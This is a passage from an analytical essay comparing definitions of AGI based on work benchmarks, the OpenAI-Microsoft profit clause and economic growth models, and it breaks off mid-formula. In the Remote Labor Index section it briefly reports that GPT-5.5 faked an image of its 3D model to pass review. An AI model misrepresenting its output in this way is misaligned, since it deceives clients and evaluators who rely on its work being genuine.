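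Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, from 2025, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The top score had reached 74% by February 2026, and in April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for that model. Tech Trenches emphasizes that OpenAI left GDPval out of the Astra launch in September. The omission proves little, as Tech Trenches concedes, but GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of its own definition of AGI. By November the company was using an internal sequel with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK doesn't give scores for the sequel, only an improvement of 6.2 percentage points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

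An 85% score does not mean that AI can do 85% of the work, even in those 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual tasks and any that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or talking to other people. The model also gets complete instructions and one attempt, whereas employees often have to find out what their boss wants. Models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. Despite the benchmark's name, its scores are not weighted by GDP, and every occupation supplies five of the 220 tasks regardless of its wage bill.

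Some of the tasks are also becoming outdated. Brand and Burnham, who reviewed the public tasks for the research group Epoch AI, found that about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, a task that is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, consider it a mistake to choose tasks by GDP share. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design and quantitative trading and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. This selection of fields is sensible for predicting revenue but a poor sample for the charter's definition, since a good deal of economically valuable work happens in the omitted fields.

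### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI on complete projects. One of them, Hendrycks, also led the 100-point definition of AGI. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold examples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers discarded projects that needed physical labour, teamwork, contact with the client or a long wait before the result could be judged. This left 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and video. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, though the median cost was $200.

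An AI agent gets the brief and the client's files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

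Weighting projects by their dollar value changes the results, as it did in the invented economy. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they accounted for 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 (1.7% against 2.1%) but would have earned more from them ($1,180 against $858).

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the jump to July 2026 and gives the best rate as 16.1%. Some of the increase came from giving the agents more time and resources. The first agents had an hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget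 of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

These budgets allow a price test. Suppose a client lets Fable 5 try first, at $150, and hires a freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8%, the attempt pays for itself only if the freelancer would have charged more than about $950, and half the projects cost $200 or less. Most runs cost less than the $150 cap, so the real break-even point is lower, but the client would also have to spend time checking the work. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by what they call autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if the client uses the cheapest method that works for each one. This measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so in effect it assumes that the client knows beforehand which projects AI can do.

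The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators had found. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which an evaluator can catch only by opening the model. Certifying that a system meets any work-based definition of AGI would require many skilled people, at least until AI judges improve.

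### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240, mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| To pass | Expert rates it at least as good as a professional's | Reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
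| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the gap in GPT-5.5's scores probably comes mostly from differences in the kind of work tested. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia because evaluators have to be able to judge the result by looking or listening. Language models are weaker at multimedia than at text, and in this test they work on Linux, where they have to use substitutes such as GIMP because applications like Photoshop aren't available.

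Brand and Burnham also mention that the freelance projects take people much longer, but length explains little. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancer, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours.

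GDPval therefore probably overstates how much digital work AI can do, and the Remote Labor Index probably understates it. To measure AI against the charter's definition, someone would have to estimate how much of each kind of work the economy contains and include physical work, which neither test covers.

Both tests are also more orderly than most office work, because the model receives only the files it needs. AA-Briefcase, the test behind the cost figures from The Decoder, uses projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. In June 2026 the leading model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models usually did the obvious things but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

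In the most recent evidence, from November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees. One research group's work is a tiny sample, but an employer judging AI as it would judge staff is close to what the charter seems to mean. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people would keep their jobs but spend more of their time delegating to AI and checking its work, as many programmers already do.

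### Whether work is the right measure

Aguilera Briones rated the charter's definition "partial" on all five criteria. Competent judges could in principle agree on a test, but it would be enormous and contested. The definition covers many fields, but whoever applies it chooses the occupations. It implies some autonomy but doesn't specify how much. It compares AI with human workers without specifying which ones, and it has no procedure for updating the list of occupations. OpenAI wrote the definition and could revise it internally, with no published process for doing so. No other definition that Aguilera Briones scored was rated partial on every criterion. The definitions based on a well-educated adult and on learning efficiency each did better on three criteria and worse on none.

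The best argument for the charter's approach, which Aguilera Briones sets out fairly, is that it measures what society cares about. Most people would have little reason to worry about when AGI arrives if it had no effect on their work. The counterargument is that economic value is not a mental ability. Companies may replace workers with a system because it is cheap and works at scale, even if it cannot think as well as they do. A system may also match human thinking in a field with no jobs, such as proving theorems that nobody would pay for, without that ability counting toward AGI under the charter's definition.

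The objection about cheap replacements works against the adoption reading but not against the charter's own words, since a chatbot that does a worse job than the staff it replaced has not outperformed them. Theorems are a problem on either reading. Aguilera Briones's inconclusive verdict on economic definitions also assumes that adoption is what counts, because it depended on whether AI was replacing labour. If ability is what counts, GDPval alone would suggest that AI has passed the charter's threshold for a narrow set of office tasks, but the tests of whole projects suggest that it had not done so for complete jobs by late 2026.

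## Definitions by profit or revenue

Company profits are audited every year, unlike claims about "most economically valuable work". The best-known attempt at a financial test of AGI comes from the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest early investor. From July 2019 to April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

### What the clause was for

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company. OpenAI (2019) proposed instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI was under no obligation to license any particular technology and that the licences would help pay for building AGI. The deal did not cover AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit parent had to ensure that AGI benefited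 everyone, which would be hard if one company already held the commercial rights.

The 2019 announcement defined AGI by capability, as a system that masters more fields than any one person could, each at the level of a world expert. The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, used a different definition. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in the words of OpenAI's charter, but with the singular "a highly autonomous system" in place of the plural. A collection of narrow programs would therefore not have qualified.

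OpenAI's board would decide when a system met the definition. When VentureBeat looked into this in November 2023, three of the board's six members, Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, ran the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called it unusual for a board to rule on something so operational but saw no legal obstacle. He did expect trouble if OpenAI took its nonprofit mission seriously, because Microsoft's commercial interests could then conflict directly with those of the nonprofit board.

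OpenAI could end much of Microsoft's access to its technology by announcing that it had achieved AGI, and nobody outside the company had to agree. Microsoft, its biggest investor, therefore had reason to want a firmer definition.

### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test for AGI. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could receive. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors. Neither company has published the agreement.

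The threshold was the sum of the capped returns that OpenAI's early investors could collect, and does not seem to come from any theory of intelligence. Most of it was probably Microsoft's. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, by which time Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, roughly a seventh of the targeted return. The threshold kept OpenAI from declaring AGI before its systems were profitable enough to pay Microsoft in full.

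Press accounts differ on whether the test requires anything besides profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a test in which the systems have to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and generate the returns. On that account, a very profitable but narrow product would not have counted. Willison treats the profit figure as the whole definition, but the words "only when" in the quoted passage make profit necessary for AGI, not sufficient.

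The accounts also differ on whether OpenAI had to actually earn the profits. Suppose it builds a system in 2027 that then earns $10 billion a year in profit. AGI arrives in 2027 if the ability to generate $100 billion is enough, but not until 2037 if the money has to come in first. An accountant could certify the 2037 date, but the 2027 date depends on a ten-year forecast of prices, costs and competition, which the two companies could have argued about indefinitely. Using the word "ability" therefore removed much of the certainty that a money threshold was meant to provide.

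Even under a test of actual profits, Microsoft could have influenced whether OpenAI reached the level that would end Microsoft's rights. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main supplier of computing, and what it charged reduced OpenAI's profits.

When The Information's report appeared, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The Decoder cites a source who said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed up to 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, the clause threatened Microsoft less than outsiders assumed, at least until 2030.

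### From a panel to a date

By 2025 the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft were both dismissive of the term AGI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones. The Decoder remarked that the term still mattered enough to hold up deals worth billions. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

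Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its licence to the models and products until 2032, even for models that came after AGI.

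The revenue share was roughly 20%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If OpenAI's sales were $50 billion a year, a verdict in its favour would have saved it about $10 billion a year and cost Microsoft the same amount. Nobody outside the two companies knew how the panel would work or what definition it would apply. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed, but they again did not disclose the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

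Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the arrangement. Microsoft announced on 27 April that, under the amended deal, OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the rate stays at 20% and the companies have not disclosed the cap.

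| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not relevant |
| Microsoft's licence to models | Technology short of AGI | To 2032, AGI included | To 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Only on pre-AGI terms | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

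Brockman confirmed the change at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes this remark from The New Stack's report. Brockman ended the same briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

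Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest it. By September, no payments depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amended deal and the welcome, and acknowledges that the dates do not establish a motive. But the claim cost OpenAI nothing under the contract, so its willingness to make it is weaker evidence of AGI than it would have been a year earlier.

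### An AI that earns the money itself

The 2023 threshold was $100 billion in profits for a company that sells AI, and the company's staff, brand and customer contracts would all have helped to earn that money. Two smaller tests are meant to avoid this problem by having the AI earn the money itself.

Mustafa Suleyman, now chief executive of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a definition based on profit in 2023 with Michael Bhaskar. As Directions on Microsoft (2025) describes it, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million by investing it. This would take reasoning, analysis and forecasting, and anyone could check the result from the bank balance.

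Luck is the main difficulty. A program that stakes the whole $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one will reach $1 million one time in ten, with no intelligence. If 100 developers tried this, about ten would pass, and those ten would be the most likely to publicize their results. Three successes in a row would be far more convincing, since the betting program would manage that only once in a thousand attempts. A deadline matters too, because an index fund that grows 7% a year turns $100,000 into $1 million in about 34 years. Even repeated, quick successes might come from a program that can only trade.

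A test that a podcast host put to Jensen Huang in March 2026 requires a broader range of abilities. An AI would have to build and run a billion-dollar company without help. It would need to find a product, win customers, handle suppliers and complaints, and recover from its mistakes, and few narrow programs could do all of that.

The host's question was looser than it sounds. NDTV's columnist noticed that the company did not have to survive, so one that made a fortune from a craze and collapsed within a month would pass. "Billion-dollar" could also refer to the company's sales or its valuation. These can differ widely, and investors may put a high value on a company that has never made an annual profit. An AI could therefore pass by persuading investors, though the test seems to be about a different skill. A stricter version would require the company to make a profit for several years without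 people doing the difficult parts.

### Why profit and capability come apart

A narrow product can earn $100 billion, particularly when the threshold is a running total with no deadline. If 500 million people pay $20 a month for a photo editor that costs $18 a month per user to provide, it makes $12 billion in profit a year and passes $100 billion in its ninth year. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the iPhone. The combined test that The Decoder describes would exclude the photo editor because it also requires outperforming people at work.

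There is no similar fix for the opposite case, in which a general system earns very little. Suppose an AI can do any office job as well as a professional, an hour of its work costs $1 in computing, and customers would pay up to $50 for that hour. If only one company has this system and charges $40, it might sell 10 billion hours a year. If three rivals then build equally good systems, the firms undercut each other until the price is $1.05. Total use rises to 40 billion hours a year, because many more jobs are worth doing at that price, and each firm sells 10 billion.

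| | Price per hour | Hours sold by each firm | Revenue | Profit | Time to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | $40 | 10 billion | $400 billion | $390 billion | About 3 months |
| Four equal rivals | $1.05 | 10 billion | $10.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 200 years |
| Model given away | $0 | None | $0 | $0 | Never |

The original company's system is identical in all three rows, and in the first two it does the same amount of work. Yet under an earnings definition, it would count as AGI by spring in one world and only after two centuries in another. The price fell because customers could get the same thing elsewhere, and the work was just as useful as before. On the 10 billion hours that people would have bought at $40, the total gain is $490 billion a year either way. The single seller gets $390 billion of it and customers get $100 billion, while under competition customers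 get almost all of it.

Economists would expect the price to rise above $1.05, because it does not cover the cost of training. If each firm spends $5 billion a year on new models, it loses $4.5 billion a year at that price, and some firms would quit or merge until the rest could charge more. Even if the price settled at $1.60 with the same sales, each firm would make only $1 billion a year after training costs and would need a century to reach the threshold. Imperfect competition can therefore keep profits low even when models are highly capable, and two or three strong rivals may be enough.

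The financial columnist Matt Levine wrote a joke version of this in 2023, which Willison quotes. OpenAI builds a benevolent superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, and creates such abundance that nobody needs Microsoft's products. Under a profit-based definition, if the abundance came before the investors were paid, OpenAI might never earn enough for its superintelligence to count as AGI.

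Profit also depends on legal arrangements. Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could sell API access to OpenAI's models. Exclusive rights usually support higher prices, so this exclusivity, which was supposed to end when AGI was reached, may have helped OpenAI and Microsoft earn the profits that would have counted towards reaching AGI.

### Actual revenues in 2026

AI companies now sell enough that $100 billion looks less remote than it did in 2023. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, which is a pace of sales, not a year's total.

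This $100 billion differs from the $100 billion in the 2023 agreement, which was one company's total profit over any number of years. Revenue is what customers pay, before the seller covers computing, salaries, training and, in OpenAI's case, Microsoft's 20% share. A company with annual sales of $50 billion and a 10% profit margin makes $5 billion a year and needs 20 years to reach the profit threshold. If it spends $55 billion a year instead, it moves further from the threshold every year, however good its models are.

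NDTV cites news reports that Anthropic projects about $200 billion in annual revenue by 2028. If it kept a fifth of that as profit each year, it would make $100 billion in two and a half years. The projection may be wrong, and the profit margin is an assumption, but an AI company could plausibly pass the old $100 billion profit threshold around 2030 by selling coding and office tools, before people agree that AI can do most economically valuable work.

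### What money is good evidence of

There are still serious reasons to define AGI by profit or revenue. Outside accountants check the books, and lying to investors about them is a crime. Profit is also hard to fake for long, whereas developers can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar problems. Above all, profit shows that customers found the work worth paying for. Someone who pays an AI to do their accounts finds out about errors that a tester might not think to look for, and can stop paying.

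This defence supports profit better than revenue. A company with generous investors can sell below cost and report fast-growing sales for years, which shows only that customers like subsidised prices. Some of the industry's revenue is also not independent evidence of demand. NDTV describes how Nvidia invests in AI companies that then spend the money on computing, so that some of it returns to Nvidia as sales. This inflates Nvidia's revenue more than that of model makers such as OpenAI, because the investments they receive don't count as revenue. Profit is harder to inflate, but in a young industry it may come years after the AI has the relevant ability.

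Large profits from an AI that does many kinds of paid work would therefore be good evidence that it is useful, although auditors do not separate the profit due to the model from the profit due to the brand or sales staff. Small profits would be poor evidence about its ability, for the reasons in the pricing example. Profits also exclude the benefits users get without paying.

Financial terms work better in a contract than as a definition of AGI. Microsoft wanted assurance that it would be paid, and OpenAI wanted its obligations to end at some point. In April 2026, the two companies agreed on an end date and a cap on total payments, which meet both needs without requiring anyone to decide whether AGI has been achieved.

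## Definitions by growth of the whole economy

When AI companies compete hard, most of the gain from their products goes to customers, so a definition based on the companies' earnings leaves it out. Growth definitions use the output of the whole economy to measure that gain, whoever receives it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects the big winners from AI to be the industries that use it, not technology companies, and he would judge AI by economic growth.

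### Nadella's benchmark

In the February 2025 podcast interview *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, what the company would do with AI sales that might reach $130 billion a year. Nadella answered that GDP growth had to come first. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce AGI themselves, and said that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%".

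His figures for rich countries are less clear. Patel's transcript has "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%", while TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment* punctuates the sentence so that the 7% applies to the developed world. Nadella most likely meant that rich countries would grow 7% a year in current prices and 5% after inflation. He did not specify whether the 10% for the world was also after inflation, but it would have to be, since high inflation alone can produce 10% growth in current prices.

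He also understated today's growth, describing rich countries as growing about 2%, or zero after inflation. The usual figure of about 2% already allows for inflation. Even so, 5% would be a big change. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2%, 14 years at 5% and a little over 7 years at 10%.

Patel pointed out that 10% growth would add about $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy, and asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion on AI rather than $800 billion. Nadella said that supply has to bear some relation to what customers will pay for. He seems to have meant the 10% as a standard for judging AI, and was not investing as though he expected it soon.

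### Transformative AI

Forecasters often use the term transformative AI instead of AGI. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced it in 2016 to mean AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not require any particular ability, so a collection of narrow systems could qualify.

The comparison has since become common. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a 2026 statement warning that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates of AI's effect over the next decade are very small. His estimates are compatible with the statement, which concerns only what could happen. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and did not sign, has compared the arrival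 of AGI to ten industrial revolutions at ten times the speed.

Nadella asked for "Industrial Revolution type of growth", but growth during the original Industrial Revolution fell far short of his benchmark. Britain's economy grew only about 1 to 2% a year in the decades around 1800, which would be ordinary or disappointing today. It was a revolution because growth kept going and because people moved from farms to factories.

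Some researchers have therefore set a numerical threshold for explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) follows an earlier report by Tom Davidson in using 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate, which would double world output in under three years. It defines growth as explosive if the world's real output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it then rose to 90 the next year, it would have grown 50% but would still be below the required 130. The paper counts only output that statistical agencies would measure, so benefits that GDP leaves out would not count toward the threshold.

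### Competence and coordination

The newest proposal does not include a growth rate. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, a Google DeepMind essay published by the DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that tests of a single AI system are a poor guide to economic change. Their paper *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) contains the full model.

The paper starts from the fact that companies compete with one another as organisations. Every worker, human or AI, has some skills, which together make up competence, and a separate ability to work with others, called coordination. In the paper's example there are fourteen people and two skills, coding and writing. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are very good at working with others. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average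 scores, which is low if either score is low:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder alone gets 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and gets 5. An AI that scores 3 at both would beat either person alone but lose to the team. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage mosaic intelligence.

Coordination determines how large a company can usefully become. In the example, with *m* workers whose average coordination score is *c*:

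output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the effect of coordinating with more people, which lowers output whenever *c* is below 1. Output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. The coders and writers have a coordination score *c* of 0.75, so their best team has 6 people. At 0.9 the best size would be between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it would be 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger company always produces more per worker. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant company does not employ everybody. In this model, the reason is that human coordination stays below 1.

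Competence multiplies output equally at every company size, so it makes companies more productive without making them larger. The paper combines the two abilities into four regimes. Wages are measured in units of the cost of running one copy of the AI. Before AI arrives, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41.

| Regime | What the AI can do | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least average human competence and coordination, but not better than the best person at every task; coordination below 1 | Everyone keeps a job; specialists earn 2.90 and coordinators 1.30 |
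| Supercompetent AI | Better than every person at both tasks; coordination no higher than 1 | AI companies stay at about seven copies; coordinators earn 0.48 and specialists 0.39 |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best person at every task | One giant AI company supplies the large market; some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Superintelligence | Better than every person at everything, with coordination above 1 | One giant AI company again; all coordinators lose their jobs, while specialists work in a small niche market |

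Wages fall under minimal AGI, but the paper's figures imply that the price of what these workers make also falls by nearly a third. Specialists can therefore buy about as much of it as before, and the coordinators are the ones who end up worse off.

In a note about the essay, Imas says the thresholds are based on how they transform the economy. That description fits the coordination threshold, the point where doubling the number of AI workers more than doubles their output, but the competence thresholds compare AI with people, much as capability definitions do. The model also leaves out GDP growth, since it compares two states of the economy without tracing how fast output rises between them. Imas and colleagues stress that the results are scenarios, not forecasts.

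One advantage of the coordination threshold is that researchers can test it in a laboratory by adding copies of an AI and measuring how much more they produce. Experiments by Toby Ord, which the paper cites, imply that doubling a team of AI agents currently raises output by between 39% and 60%. This is well short of doubling output, although it ignores the value of finishing sooner. Results from a small team may not hold for a company of a million agents. The model assumes that they do, because its giant company depends on an agent's coordination score staying the same at any size.

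### Hard cases

If a laboratory built an AGI and kept it secret, world GDP would not change, so Nadella's benchmark would not count the system as AGI. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI already has an unreleased model stronger than Astra. The competence and coordination thresholds would count the system, because the laboratory could measure both abilities without selling anything. A finance ministry might accept Nadella's benchmark, since a secret system has little effect on tax receipts. But a regulator worried about what the system could do would learn of it too late if it relied on that benchmark.

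Law could also keep a publicly known system from raising growth. Nadella told Patel that nobody can deploy such systems today unless a person takes legal responsibility for them. If two countries had the same AGI but the first barred it from hospitals and courtrooms, the first might grow at 3% and the second at 10%. Under a growth definition applied country by country, only the second would count as having AGI, although the software is identical. This makes sense only if "AGI" describes an economy rather than a machine.

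Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation is unlikely to hold growth down for decades, because the reward for not going along with it would be so large. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, and with Industrial Revolution machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers moved both, and the government eventually gave up the bans. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, regulation would only delay the growth. But during a ten-year delay, a definition based on growth would still wrongly imply that AGI had not arrived.

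Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and argues that the delay is normal. Industries need many complementary innovations before they can use a general technology well, and these arrive at the pace of human institutions. On this view, people can recognise AGI by its effects only in retrospect.

Growth can also be very fast without AI. Guyana began pumping oil in late 2019, and its real GDP grew by more than 60% in 2022. China averaged close to 10% a year between 1980 and 2010, mostly by adopting technology that richer countries already had and by moving people out of farming. A single country could therefore meet a growth threshold without AGI.

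Local booms and catch-up growth are much less likely to meet a threshold set for the whole world. Guyana's boom added less than a hundredth of 1% to world output. If countries producing half the world's output grew 10% a year and the rest grew 2%, the world would grow only 6%, and world growth has not reached 7% in any year since 1960. Catch-up growth alone is therefore very unlikely to raise world growth to Nadella's 10%.

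His 5% threshold for rich countries is much weaker. The US economy grew about 7% in 1984 and about 6% in 2021, both times while recovering from a recession. Measured against the previous peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, growth in 2021 would be about 4%. Requiring growth to stay above 5% for, say, five years would also exclude most recoveries, but it would delay the answer by five years.

### Why AGI might bring explosive growth

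Growth definitions assume that AGI would greatly speed up economic growth. Today, companies can't produce more workers to use the capital they add, such as machines and buildings. If capital's share of income is 0.4, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same therefore raises output by only about 32%. If AI could do people's work, companies could build workers too. Doubling both capital and workers would double output, and some of the extra output would pay for more of both. Some of the new workers would also do research that makes all the others more productive.

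The argument depends on AI substituting for human labour across nearly all kinds of work. Restrepo (2025) makes this part of the definition, using AGI to mean that computing power can feasibly do all economically valuable work. Real systems might fall short of that, and people may want some work done only by other people. In Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas calls this the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved. Nobody can manufacture more human hours, so growth would slow if spending shifted heavily to that sector. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such preferences are strong enough to block explosive growth. The sector's current size is probably a poor guide to its future size, since people may spend much more on human company once everything else is cheap.

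The next requirement is that AI workers are cheap to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how fast an economy would grow if it simply kept building machines and AI workers, with no new technology at all. Their condition for growth of 30% amounts to:

growth = 30% × saving rate × (150,000 ÷ cost per AI worker)^0.7

The cost is in dollars, the saving rate is the share of output invested, and the exponent is labour's share of income. They estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second and that this much computing costs about $15,000 per worker. With a saving rate of 20%, typical of Western countries, the formula gives growth of 30%.

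That figure depends heavily on the cost per worker. Other estimates of the brain's computing speed are ten times higher, which would make a worker cost $150,000 and bring growth down to 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu's own inputs also seem to imply more than $15,000. They assume a $30,000 chip that uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years and runs at the speed of about 1.6 brains, which works out at $37,500 per worker and growth of about 16%. Computing has become cheaper since 2023, so $15,000 may be nearer the truth now than it was then. Robots would add to the cost of physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that supply is also a problem, because all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million such workers, fewer than the US labour force.

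Investors would then have to keep putting output back into chips and machines. A 20% saving rate is unremarkable, but people who expect to be far richer in a few years have less reason to save. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If 30% of the capital stock needed replacing every year, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the saving rate would have to be about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Reinvestment also can't increase inputs that are in fixed supply. If land and minerals were fixed and accounted for 10% of costs, doubling everything else would raise output by about 87%, and each further round of reinvestment would bring in less. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise this objection rarely calculate how much growth the limits would still allow. The complaint is fair, because an economy could expand enormously before it ran out of land.

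The last part of the argument is that more researchers can raise everyone's output, because any number of people can use the same idea. Ideas also get harder to find, however. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from US data which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises total factor productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If doubling machines and AI workers also doubles output directly, output rises by a factor of 2.5 in all. That is more than enough to double the inputs again, so growth accelerates. If other limits mean that doubling the inputs directly raises output by a factor of only 2^0.6, the total increase is a factor of 2^0.92, or about 1.9, and growth gradually slows. The break-even exponent for the direct effect is 0.68.

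It may not be possible to fully automate research either. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The exponent of 0.32 also comes from decades in which people did the research, so it may not hold if the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

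### The bottleneck formula

The most influential objection to explosive growth is that AI may automate most tasks but not all of them, and that the remaining tasks will limit growth. Economists call these tasks bottlenecks or weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, producers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is close to 0, producers use tasks in nearly fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an unlimited amount of one task.

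Take an economy with many equally important tasks and a total amount of labour and other inputs, X. Output Y is then a kind of average of how much of each task, y, gets done:

Y = [average of y^(−r)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

At first producers spread their inputs evenly, each task gets X, and Y = X. Now suppose that a share s of the tasks becomes free. Producers can do unlimited amounts of these, so for them y^(−r) falls to zero and they drop out of the sum. All the inputs move to the remaining tasks, which make up a share 1 − s, and each of those gets X/(1 − s). Output becomes:

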